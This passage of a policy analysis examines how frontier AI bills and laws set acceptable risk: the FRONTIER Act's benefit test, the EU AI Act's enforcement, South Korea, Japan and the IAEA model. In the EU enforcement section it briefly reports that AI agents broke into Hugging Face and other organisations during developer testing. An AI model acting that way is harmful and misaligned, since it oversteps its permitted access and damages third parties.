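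H.R. 9925 includes the benefits of AI in its standard for mitigating risk, though it can look like a mandate with a single goal because it has no clause directing its regulator to promote American AI. Under a definition on the bill's second page, mitigation reaches an acceptable level if it is adequate to ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, "taking into consideration the probability and magnitude" of both. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill calls this the benchmark for the private assessments.

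The definition does not specify whose benefits count, so they could include savings for users, medical discoveries, profits for the developer or a military lead over China. The sponsors' statements suggest a broad reading. In the press release *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Obernolte says the bill will protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep the United States "the global leader in AI", and Trahan promises protection "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". A press release is not law, but nothing in the definition stops an assessor from counting national competitiveness as a benefit.

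An invented example shows how much the test leaves open. The most natural way to apply it is to multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the loss it would cause, and compare the result with the expected benefits. If B is the benefit, L the loss and p the probability, the model passes when p × L is less than B, which means when p is less than B ÷ L. All the figures here are made up:

| Anticipated benefits (B) | Loss in a catastrophe (L) | The model passes if the probability is below |
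|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $200 billion | 10% |
| $20 billion | $10 trillion | 0.2% |
| $2 billion | $10 trillion | 0.02% |
| $2 trillion | $10 trillion | 20% |

In the first row, a model with a 9% chance of causing a $200 billion disaster passes. In the second, the benefits are the same but the disaster is fifty times as large, so the limit on its probability falls to a fiftieth. The last row is the most worrying, because the test permits more danger as AI becomes more valuable. A model expected to produce $2 trillion of benefits could pass with nearly a one in five chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe.

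Experts can help with some of these inputs, but several are value judgements. Deaths, for example, have no market price. American agencies commonly value a prevented death at somewhat over $10 million when they assess regulations. At $10 million per death, a $200 billion loss corresponds to 20,000 deaths and a $10 trillion loss to a million. An assessor who valued each life at twice as much would halve the permitted probability.

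The limit also depends on whose lives the assessor counts. If the catastrophe would kill everyone on Earth, about 8 billion people, and the benefits were $20 billion, the limit would be about one in four million. If the assessor counted only Americans, it would be about one in 170,000, more than twenty times as lenient. Neither figure includes future generations, and many people would refuse to put a dollar value on human extinction at all.

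The third row of the table comes from a choice the definition leaves open, which is whether to count all of a new model's benefits or only those that existing models can't provide. Suppose a new model would produce $20 billion of benefits, but users could get $18 billion of that from a model already on sale. The assessor could credit the new model with $20 billion or with $2 billion, and this choice changes the limit on risk tenfold.

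Probability is in principle a question of fact, but when experts disagree, someone must decide how to use their estimates. If one expert estimates the risk at 0.05% and another at 0.3%, a model passes a 0.2% limit only if the assessor uses the average, 0.175%, rather than the more cautious estimate. "Outweigh" also doesn't have to mean a comparison of averages. Someone who thinks society should give extra weight to disasters from which it can't recover would set a stricter limit on the same evidence.

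The test has two further weaknesses, which would remain even if everyone agreed on the inputs. First, it compares total benefits with total risk, so a developer can pass even if it could cheaply have made the model safer. For example, a model with $20 billion of benefits and a 5% chance of a $200 billion catastrophe would pass, because its expected loss is $10 billion. A $100 million safeguard that cut the chance to 1% would reduce the expected loss by $8 billion, but the developer could leave it out and still pass. Economists would normally recommend any safeguard that saves more than it costs, so the test is flawed even as cost-benefit analysis.

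The test also applies to each model separately. If ten models each carried an independent 5% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 40%. All ten could pass without anyone having to ask whether the country would accept the combined risk.

### Private verifiers under a Commerce Department official

The bill assigns this weighing to independent verification organizations, which are private bodies licensed to assess developers' safety measures. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and the bill gives the post no fixed term and no protection from dismissal.

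An applicant for a verifier's licence must submit a plan describing the tests, metrics and methods it will use. The Under Secretary must find that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation, and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. Each very large developer hires a licensed verifier and must give it access to records, staff and systems. The verifier reports at least every six months on whether the risk is acceptable and recommends corrections if it isn't. The developer then has fourteen days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier has seven more days to give an opinion on whether that is enough.

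A developer that refuses access or misleads the government in its written response to the assessment faces fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill sets no fine for leaving the risk at an unacceptable level. The Under Secretary could perhaps close this gap, because the licensing rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action". Otherwise, an unfavourable report puts pressure on the developer through publicity and, in the worst cases, can lead to use of the separate emergency power.

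The verifier faces more direct pressure. If models it has approved do not reach acceptable levels, the Under Secretary must revoke the verifier's licence, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer ignored the advice. This is a sensible incentive, but it requires the Under Secretary to repeat the verifier's weighing. A verifier that counted broad economic benefits could lose its licence if the Under Secretary didn't count them, or keep it if the Under Secretary cared mainly about competing with China.

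The threat of lawsuits would do little to make verifiers careful. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. The bill's drafters probably feared that nobody would enter the business without this protection, since one catastrophe could bankrupt any auditor. But it leaves the fear of losing the licence as verifiers' main reason to be careful. Because developers would still be the customers, each could look for the licensed verifier whose method gave the most generous estimate of benefits.

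In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a private market for safety checks does not exist yet, so the government should do the checks itself at first and hand them over gradually if a healthy market develops. Assessors would check compliance with published standards. The bill instead uses private verifiers from the start, although it would have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, report every year on whether there are enough of them and they are independent.

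Developers would have to publish each assessment, with a summary, within 30 days. They could redact it to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, but they would have to explain the redactions, and the Under Secretary could review any that seemed too broad. This is more openness than the federal testing center now offers. However, the bill's list of contents for an assessment doesn't include estimates of the benefits or the probability, or the weight the verifier gave to each, so a reader might learn that the risk was acceptable without learning how large it was.

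The Under Secretary could resolve much of this by rule. The bill calls for regulations, with public comment, that set minimum requirements for assessments. These could set a value for a life, list the benefits that count and require verifiers to publish their figures. Such rules would make the mandate far more monitorable, but they would leave the most political choice in the law to an official whom a cabinet secretary can remove at will.

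By Tucker's standards this is worse than an ordinary vague mandate, because the choice can pass from officials to private firms. It may still be constitutional. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court also allowed a private company to help calculate the telephone subsidy payments, because the company was subordinate to the commission, which made the final decision. The Under Secretary would license the verifiers and could order extra assessments, but would not have to approve each finding, so a challenger could argue that the supervision was too loose.

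### The emergency power uses a different test

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk" without mentioning benefits. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary about a suspension but need not follow the advice.

The order could cover development and internal use as well as release. A provisional order would last up to 45 days in most cases, and the Secretary could issue it without warning if the danger was too urgent to allow any. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, with new findings required for each renewal. The developer could get a hearing within 30 days of asking for one, and the Secretary would have to show at the hearing that adequate evidence supported the order. The developer could also challenge a final order in court. Violations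 could cost $10 million a day, and people who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

These procedures are good, but the trigger can conflict with the benefit test. If the model with $2 trillion of benefits had a 5% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss would be $500 billion. That is less than the benefits, so a verifier could properly find the risk acceptable. On the same facts, the Secretary could just as properly find that a 5% chance is a foreseeable and material risk, that it is present now, and that the model must be withdrawn.

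The duty to report dangerous models also combines the two tests. A verifier must refer a model to the Secretary within 72 hours if it fails the benefit test in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but not if it poses such a risk and passes the test. The Secretary could still act in the second case, but might learn of the danger later.

One could defend the difference on the grounds that an emergency is a bad time to argue about economic forecasts, and that a short suspension loses only a few weeks of benefits. But the Secretary, whose department also promotes American industry, "may" issue an order and is never required to, so benefits can still influence the decision without appearing in the written reasons.

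The emergency section would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to send each order to Congress within three days and publish final orders, with redactions. For such restrictions, this would replace pressure under the administration's unpublished testing framework with a written decision that outsiders could criticise, an improvement that has little to do with the wording of the test.

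### The broader June draft

The benefit test first appeared in a much longer bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan released as a discussion draft in June. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the draft would have written CAISI, the federal testing center, into law with $100 million a year and made it responsible for licensing verifiers. The draft also covered AI education, layoffs, cybersecurity, research, fraud and free speech. It called for a report on federal rules that impede AI innovation, and for coalitions of friendly governments to promote American technical standards.

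Most of the other tasks went to other agencies, so that breadth does not by itself make the regulator's mandate vague. But the same center would have licensed verifiers, written voluntary standards and evaluated AI systems. The July bill separated licensing from the other two tasks by creating the new Under Secretary, whose title and duties concern security alone. In this respect the July bill is closer to a single goal, although both bills contain the benefit test.

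The June draft would have required the Department of Labor to publish forecasts of employment in occupations that AI might affect, with ranges of uncertainty, and to keep a public archive of how accurate they proved. The summary describes no similar requirement for forecasts of catastrophe. Catastrophes are too rare for such forecasts to be scored in the same way, but verifiers could forecast related events that happen more often, such as successful attempts to break a model's safeguards. The public could then use the verifiers' track records to judge which ones to trust.

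Most of the controversy concerned the June draft's preemption clause, which would have overridden state laws aimed at the development of AI models for three years. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it too weak to justify the override, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance as written because of the override.

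The July version limited the override to transparency, auditing and incident reporting about catastrophic risk, but removed the time limit. Its sponsors aimed the clause at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Read literally, the clause might not have overridden a state ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, because such a ban falls outside those three categories. Congress would then have overridden the weak version of RAISE while perhaps still allowing the strong version that New York gave up.

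The July bill also dropped the draft's protection for whistleblowers. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that employees could still report an incident confidentially to the Under Secretary, but without the draft's protection against being fired for it. This makes the scheme harder to monitor, because an employee is often the only person outside management who knows that a report is missing.

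### Trahan's revision and the rival proposals

Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill no longer overrides stronger state laws and that Obernolte, though still in talks with Trahan, has not formally joined it. The bill keeps a regulator in the Commerce Department, private verifiers and a power to block dangerous models, but it contains no binding federal safety standards. States could now set a stricter level of safety, but someone outside Congress would still have to decide what level is acceptable federally.

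On the same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Targeted News Service dates the draft text to 2 December. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states may adopt stronger rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

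The draft also contains a federal safety floor. Hashim and colleagues report that models would have to meet government standards, that government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before release or internal use, and that the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Most of these measures would start only after 18 months.

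The SAFE AI Act is much stricter than the FRONTIER Act, but that does not make its mandate clearer. A government-set standard is monitorable once it exists, but until then Congress has only delegated the choice of how strict to make it. That choice matters especially because it includes power over the pace of AI progress, and slowing progress by a year could do more harm or good than any single decision about a release. The center's other goals could also easily affect how it used this power. If the power went to officials whose present tasks include resisting foreign regulation and securing American dominance of standards, Congress would need to remove those goals first.

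Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further on one point by requiring approval before any release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A licence settles who decides and when, but the regulator still needs a standard for granting it. In October, the AI developer Anthropic circulated a draft bill to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now.

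Senator Maria Cantwell's proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), comes closest to a fixed floor. Federal agencies and national laboratories would agree on a common scale of hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set required safeguards for each level. They would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months. The scale is modeled on the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Federal examiners inside the companies would then check whether each AI model had the safeguards for its level. Their work would be "strictly focused on national security", with no role in content moderation or business decisions.

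Under this scheme, a model's commercial value would not lower the safeguards it needs. An examiner would have to establish how dangerous the model was and whether the safeguards were in place, neither of which requires forecasting economic benefits. Setting the scale would still require a value judgement, because stronger protection at a given level means less remaining risk at a higher cost. The proposal leaves that judgement to the agencies, but they would make it in advance, for all companies at once, in a published document that Congress could debate and change.

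Private auditing may begin before Congress acts. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. H.R. 9925 and H.R. 9363 will each lapse in early January unless they become law.

### Should the law weigh benefits or set a floor?

Regulators have good reason to weigh a model's benefits, because keeping a useful model off the market also does harm, for instance if it would have sped up the discovery of a medicine. Drug regulators approve highly toxic cancer treatments because the disease is worse, but would reject the same toxicity in a headache pill. A rule based only on danger would treat a model that helps design vaccines the same way as an equally dangerous one that writes advertisements. The benefits can also include safety. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help attackers, but it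 can also help the people who repair those flaws, and a regulator who ignored this might leave the country less secure.

Defenders of the FRONTIER Act could add that choosing a floor also means weighing danger against benefit, so it is more honest for the law to name both.

This is correct, but the drug comparison also shows what is wrong with the bill's test. A cancer patient gets both the drug's benefit and its risk, and can refuse it. People who never use a frontier model could die in a pandemic it helped to cause, while much of the benefit goes to its developer and customers. Drug regulators also have trials that measure benefit and harm in the same patients. A frontier model's developer can forecast revenue within days, but nobody has good data on the probability of catastrophe. A test that compares a confident forecast with a guess will tend to favour release, even if everyone involved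 is honest.

A floor, like those in nuclear law, would protect third parties however profitable the model was. Congress could also combine the two approaches by setting a maximum probability of catastrophe that no benefit can justify exceeding, and requiring developers below that maximum to adopt any safeguard that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. The maximum would stop the permitted risk from growing with the value of AI, and the second rule would require the cheap safeguard that the FRONTIER Act lets a developer leave out. Verifiers could still weigh benefits, but only within limits set by elected politicians.

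The main objection to this is that evaluators can't yet reliably distinguish a model with a 0.05% chance of causing a catastrophe from one with a 0.5% chance, so a maximum of 0.1% would be clear but wouldn't yet help. Cantwell's hazard levels avoid this problem by regulating safeguards that an examiner can see, but nobody would know how much risk remained once the safeguards were in place.

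## The EU AI Act and its enforcer

The European Union already has a regulator with the kind of powers that the American bills would create. Under the EU AI Act of 2024, its AI Office can demand documents from developers of frontier models and test the models. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has also allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to fine developers or tell them to take a model off the market. Much of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, but a separate chapter covers general-purpose models and places extra duties on developers of the most capable ones.

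### Goals without a ranking

The European Commission's *Article 1* puts all the Act's goals in one sentence. The law is meant to make the EU's internal market work better and to encourage the use of AI that is "human-centric and trustworthy", "while ensuring a high level of protection" for people's health, safety and fundamental rights, "and supporting innovation". These rights include democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection.

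This sentence doesn't clearly rank safety above the other goals. "While ensuring" could be read as a condition, so that officials may promote the market and the uptake of AI only as long as people stay well protected, which would be close to Tucker's lexicographic order. But "supporting innovation" follows the same "while", so it is as much a condition as safety is. The sentence also doesn't define a "high level", so officials can't tell from it when they have protected people enough to turn to the other goals.

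The AI Act puts the internal market first among its goals for a legal reason. The EU has no general power to legislate on safety, and it passed the Act mainly under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets it harmonise national laws to improve the internal market. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a ban on tobacco advertising because it did too little to improve that market, although the court accepted that health can be a decisive reason for a law that does improve it. An Article 114 law whose only goal was to prevent catastrophe might therefore fail in court, so the order of the Act's goals is poor evidence of what legislators cared about most.

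The AI Office has a more openly divided mandate. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) refers to a "twin objective" of promoting the uptake of AI and addressing its risks. The Office must develop ways to test the most capable models, watch for unforeseen risks and investigate possible breaches of the Act. Among its "additional tasks", it must support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI that contributes to the EU's competitiveness and growth. The decision uses "shall" for both sets of tasks and gives no rule for resolving conflicts between them, though "additional" might suggest that the second set ranks lower.

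The word "trustworthy" limits this promotional goal a little, since officials could hardly call a model trustworthy if it helped people build weapons, but most hard cases will be less obvious. The Office's operating budget comes from the AI part of the Digital Europe Programme, a fund for spreading digital technology. The Office's lead scientific adviser also has both jobs, covering "innovation and adoption" as well as testing models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

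### What counts as a systemic risk

The Act calls the danger from frontier models "systemic risk". *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the definition, which covers risks that are specific to the most capable models and can spread "at scale across the value chain". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights "or the society as a whole".

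Unlike the American laws, this definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. A pandemic would qualify, and so might a long campaign to manipulate voters. The thousand separate frauds that the FRONTIER Act doesn't cover could also count, because the harm doesn't have to occur in a single incident. The definition is so broad that two reasonable officials could disagree about whether a given harm is systemic.

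The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains that a developer whose model exceeds it can contest the classification by using the model's capabilities to show that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary and may raise or lower it, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let officials only raise theirs.

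Once a model is in this class, its developer must evaluate it, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and intrusion. The Act doesn't specify how far mitigation has to go. Cutting the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1% would mitigate the risk, and so would cutting it to one in a million.

### Developers set their own criteria

The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to fill in such details. Independent experts drafted it after consulting industry and others. Tech Policy Press reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, while X signed only the chapter on safety and security and Meta did not sign.

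Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a developer accepts or rejects a risk in four steps:

1. It identifies the risks, which must include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
2. It defines measurable tiers of capability for each of these four risks, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, and explains why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable.
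3. It tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and compares the result with its criteria, leaving a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that fail.
4. It goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and hold back or withdraw the model if necessary.

For example, a developer might define a tier as the ability to guide a biology student through making a known pathogen, and promise stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it. A competitor might define the same tier as the ability to guide someone with no training, which a model would reach later or never. The Code requires both companies to justify their choices but doesn't set the threshold itself. It also lets developers express risk in words such as "moderate", which makes companies' criteria hard to compare.

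CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, sees an advantage in making developers set their criteria in advance, because a company can't then quietly relax them when a release is due. This is better than deciding afterwards, but a developer can still revise its criteria if it records how and why and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days.

The developer is therefore the first to decide that a remaining risk is acceptable. Before release, it must send the AI Office a report with a detailed justification, the test results and random samples of the model's output, which gives the Office good material for challenging the decision. Article 55 of the Act gives a presumption of compliance only to companies that follow formal European standards, and under the Code's own terms, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. CSET's description of the Code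 as giving signatories that presumption therefore seems too strong. The Commission could accept a developer's process and still find the result too dangerous.

The public sees much less. According to CSET, developers have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Outsiders can't easily compare the levels of risk that different companies accept, or find out which levels the AI Office has challenged.

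The Code has one advantage over the FRONTIER Act in that its acceptance test doesn't call for subtracting a model's benefits from its risks. The Code must also be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. But a company that sets its own criteria can choose lenient ones for a profitable model without mentioning the profit.

### Restricting a model that European firms rely on

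Suppose 50,000 European firms use an American model to write software and answer customers. The AI Office tests the model and finds that it substantially helps criminals attack hospital computers. The developer promises a proper fix but says it will take three months.

The law clearly requires the developer to reduce the risk. Under Article 93, the Commission may request safeguards if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". It may also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Oddly, these harsher measures don't require serious concern and need only be "necessary and appropriate". If the developer offers to fix the model in three months, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case.

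The Commission can fine a developer that ignores these requests. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act leaves the Commission to decide whether three more months of danger to hospitals is worse than the disruption to 50,000 firms. Safety and health protection support withdrawing the model, while uptake, innovation and the internal market support leaving it on sale. "Appropriate" could cover either choice, and because Article 93 uses "may", the Commission could also do nothing.

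A developer could challenge a restriction in the EU courts, which would review its proportionality. The courts would ask whether the restriction can achieve its aim, whether a less restrictive measure would work equally well, and whether the disadvantages are out of proportion to the aim.

If criminals could download an equally capable model, withdrawal might fail at the first step. The second step is harder because the court needs an acceptable risk level before it can decide what is necessary, and the Act doesn't provide one. Suppose that limiting the model to vetted customers would remove 80% of the danger at little cost to European firms, while withdrawal would remove 99%. If the Commission aimed to cut the danger by three quarters, vetting would be enough and withdrawal would be unlawful, but if it aimed to remove nearly all the danger, vetting would fall short and withdrawal would pass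 this step.

EU judges have usually let political institutions decide how much risk is acceptable. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), a drug company challenged a ban that the EU's member governments had imposed on an antibiotic in animal feed because they feared it would lead to resistant bacteria. The court upheld the ban, although the EU's scientific committee had not found an immediate risk to people. It held that political institutions must determine how much risk society should accept, and that scientific experts lack the democratic legitimacy to do so. It also ruled out bans based on purely hypothetical risks, so the Commission would need some evidence about the model, though not proof that it would cause a disaster.

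In *Artegodan v Commission* (2002), the same court went further towards a ranking, holding that authorities taking precautions must put health, safety and the environment ahead of economic interests. It nonetheless annulled the Commission's decision to withdraw several slimming drugs, partly because no new scientific evidence justified the withdrawal. If the Commission acted against the model, it could cite this precedence for safety, but it would still have to show that it had examined the evidence carefully. Judges mostly correct only clear errors in such technical assessments, so they would probably uphold a well-documented restriction.

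Court review is also one-sided. The developer can sue over a restriction, but a hospital patient would find it very hard to sue over the lack of one, because EU courts rarely let individuals force the Commission to act against someone else. If officials fear losing in court, they have more reason to be lenient than strict.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The first real test came when AI agents attacked other organisations while their developers were evaluating them. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three organisations. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to both companies on 31 July, two days before its new powers began.

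Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information to selected developers by early September, but does not name them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier supplied documents voluntarily and that the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

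Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed less, saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because both happened during testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points to a second exclusion in the article on the Act's scope. But Article 55 requires developers to mitigate risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as its sale and use, and people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg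 that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Coverage may depend largely on whether the models were already on sale in Europe.

The doubt follows from the AI Act's first goal, which concerns the internal market. A law with that goal starts from products that enter the market, but an AI agent can attack a company before anyone has sold the agent. If EU judges read the research exclusion broadly, the Commission might have to wait for a model's release before dealing with a danger that arose in the laboratory. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power, by contrast, would explicitly cover development and internal use.

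It is too early to conclude much from the absence of fines. Christoph notes that when the Commission began enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, it opened proceedings within months but fined nobody in the first year. Providers generally have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The unit that oversees the most capable models is also small, and a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. With few inspectors, the Office sets many of its priorities by choosing which companies to question.

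### The amendments of July 2026

The EU amended the Act just before enforcement began. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, simplifies several duties for companies and cites competitiveness and innovation as reasons for coordinating technical standards. It narrows the definition of a "safety component", reduces registration requirements and replaces a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty to support their learning. The Commission had also proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses of AI from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The amended Act keeps the powers over general-purpose models.

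Legislators wrote that they wanted to help companies "without reducing the level of protection". Some of the amendments do this by removing paperwork that another law already requires. But others delay rules that protect people, which reduces protection until those rules apply. By claiming that there was no trade-off, legislators avoided explaining how much protection they would give up to lower companies' costs.

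They were much more precise about a new ban on AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent. They limited it to realistic images of identifiable people, and required developers of general image tools to take "reasonable and adequate" precautions. They also explained in the text why this is a proportionate limit on free expression and business. Legislators can evidently settle such a conflict themselves when they care enough, though a forbidden image is easier to define than an acceptable chance of catastrophe.

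The amendments also expanded both of the AI Office's jobs. It now supervises more of the AI systems built on general-purpose models, and it can run a "regulatory sandbox" where companies try out new systems under supervision. Small companies get priority in the sandbox, to foster innovation.

### An enforcer inside the Commission

The AI Office is part of the Commission's department for digital technology, so it is not an independent agency in Tucker's sense. Legally, the Act's references to the Office mean the Commission. While the Office was still being planned, Digital Watch's *European Commission to establish European AI Office for EU AI Act enforcement* reported uncertainty about whether it would have its own political objectives. The final decision required it to follow the department's yearly plan.

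The Commission is partly independent and partly political. Voters don't elect its members, and the treaties forbid them to take instructions from national governments. But those governments nominate them, the European Parliament approves them, and Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote. Virkkunen is doing a politician's job when she weighs hospital security against the needs of European business, and 60 outside scientists advise the Office. This arrangement is fairly close to what Tucker recommends when legislators haven't agreed on a goal.

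The objection that unelected experts are making value choices is therefore weaker here than for an independent agency, but the problem of credible commitment is worse. The commissioners who enforce the Act also want Europe to use more AI, and Fortune (2026) describes a "tech sovereignty" strategy that combines regulation with economic ambition. They face pressure from abroad too, since the Trump administration has criticised the EU's digital rules and most frontier developers are American. Dismissing the entire Commission is also far too drastic a remedy for a bad decision about one model.

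Moving the Office out of the Commission would be legally difficult. In *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), the Court of Justice ruled that European institutions may not give outside bodies wide discretion over policy, and it reasoned that reconciling a treaty's conflicting objectives involves such discretion. In 2014 the Court allowed a financial agency to ban some kinds of trading in emergencies, because the law closely defined when the agency could act. An independent AI agency that inherited the unranked goals of Article 1 could be challenged under *Meroni*. To be safe, legislators would first have to narrow the discretion they delegated, which Tucker would want them to do anyway.

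### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, aims to protect people's rights and dignity, improve their quality of life and strengthen national competitiveness, but it doesn't rank these goals. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify, assess and reduce risks and prepare for safety incidents, but the law doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk. The Ministry of Science and ICT both enforces these duties and promotes the AI industry. The highest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised at least a year without fines. For now, the ministry can therefore favour growth while the companies it supervises face little legal risk.

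Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has a clearer direction. It aims to improve people's lives and develop the economy by promoting AI research and use, and its principles include making Japan's AI industry more competitive internationally. Safety appears mainly as a reason for transparency, because misuse could lead to crime, leaks of personal data or breaches of copyright. The government can investigate harmful cases and advise companies, but it cannot fine them or withdraw a model under the act. Because the legislature has largely chosen promotion, Japanese officials have little need to weigh growth against safety in individual cases.

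## Proposals for an international AI agency

National laws on frontier models cover only companies that train or sell models in the country that passed them, but a pandemic or a rogue AI agent would cross borders easily. Since 2023, politicians, academics and companies have called for an international AI agency, usually modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that a candidate for the UN's top post also drew the comparison with the IAEA in September. But the IAEA is an odd model for a single safety mandate, because it has had two goals since it began work in 1957.

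### The nuclear agency's two goals

Under Article II of the IAEA's Statute, the agency must try to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" worldwide. It must also ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its assistance "in such a way as to further any military purpose".

The IAEA's tenth-anniversary article, *Ten Years Old*, calls these objectives "clear". Each is fairly clear alone, but the Statute doesn't rank them or specify how to divide a budget between them. Its instructions to spend resources for "the greatest possible general benefit" and to bear in mind the special needs of poorer regions favour promotion, if anything. The duty to prevent military use was also narrow at first, covering only what the agency had supplied or supervised and whatever governments asked it to check. A country that built its own reactor could therefore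 use it to make a bomb without misusing any IAEA assistance.

The two goals came from a bargain. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful uses. The nuclear powers could no longer keep the technology secret, so they wanted some control over how it spread. Other countries wanted reactors and medical isotopes, and several, notably India, resented inspections that the nuclear powers would not face. The Statute offered these countries help and let inspectors check what they did with it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 extended the bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections of all their nuclear material, in return for access to peaceful technology and a promise of disarmament talks.

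The goals have competed for money. Members pay for safeguards, the agency's term for inspections and accounting for nuclear material, mainly through compulsory dues. They pay for most technical assistance through voluntary contributions, which makes assistance easier to cut. Poorer members have complained about this for decades, and in budget talks they have often wanted assistance to grow along with safeguards.

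Promotion has sometimes helped the inspectors, because the agency could withhold its help. In 2006 Iran asked for help with the safety of a heavy-water reactor at Arak. The IAEA ordinarily helps with reactor safety, but this reactor could also have produced plutonium for weapons, and the agency's board declined to approve the project. The board suspended many other projects in Iran the next year, after the UN Security Council imposed sanctions.

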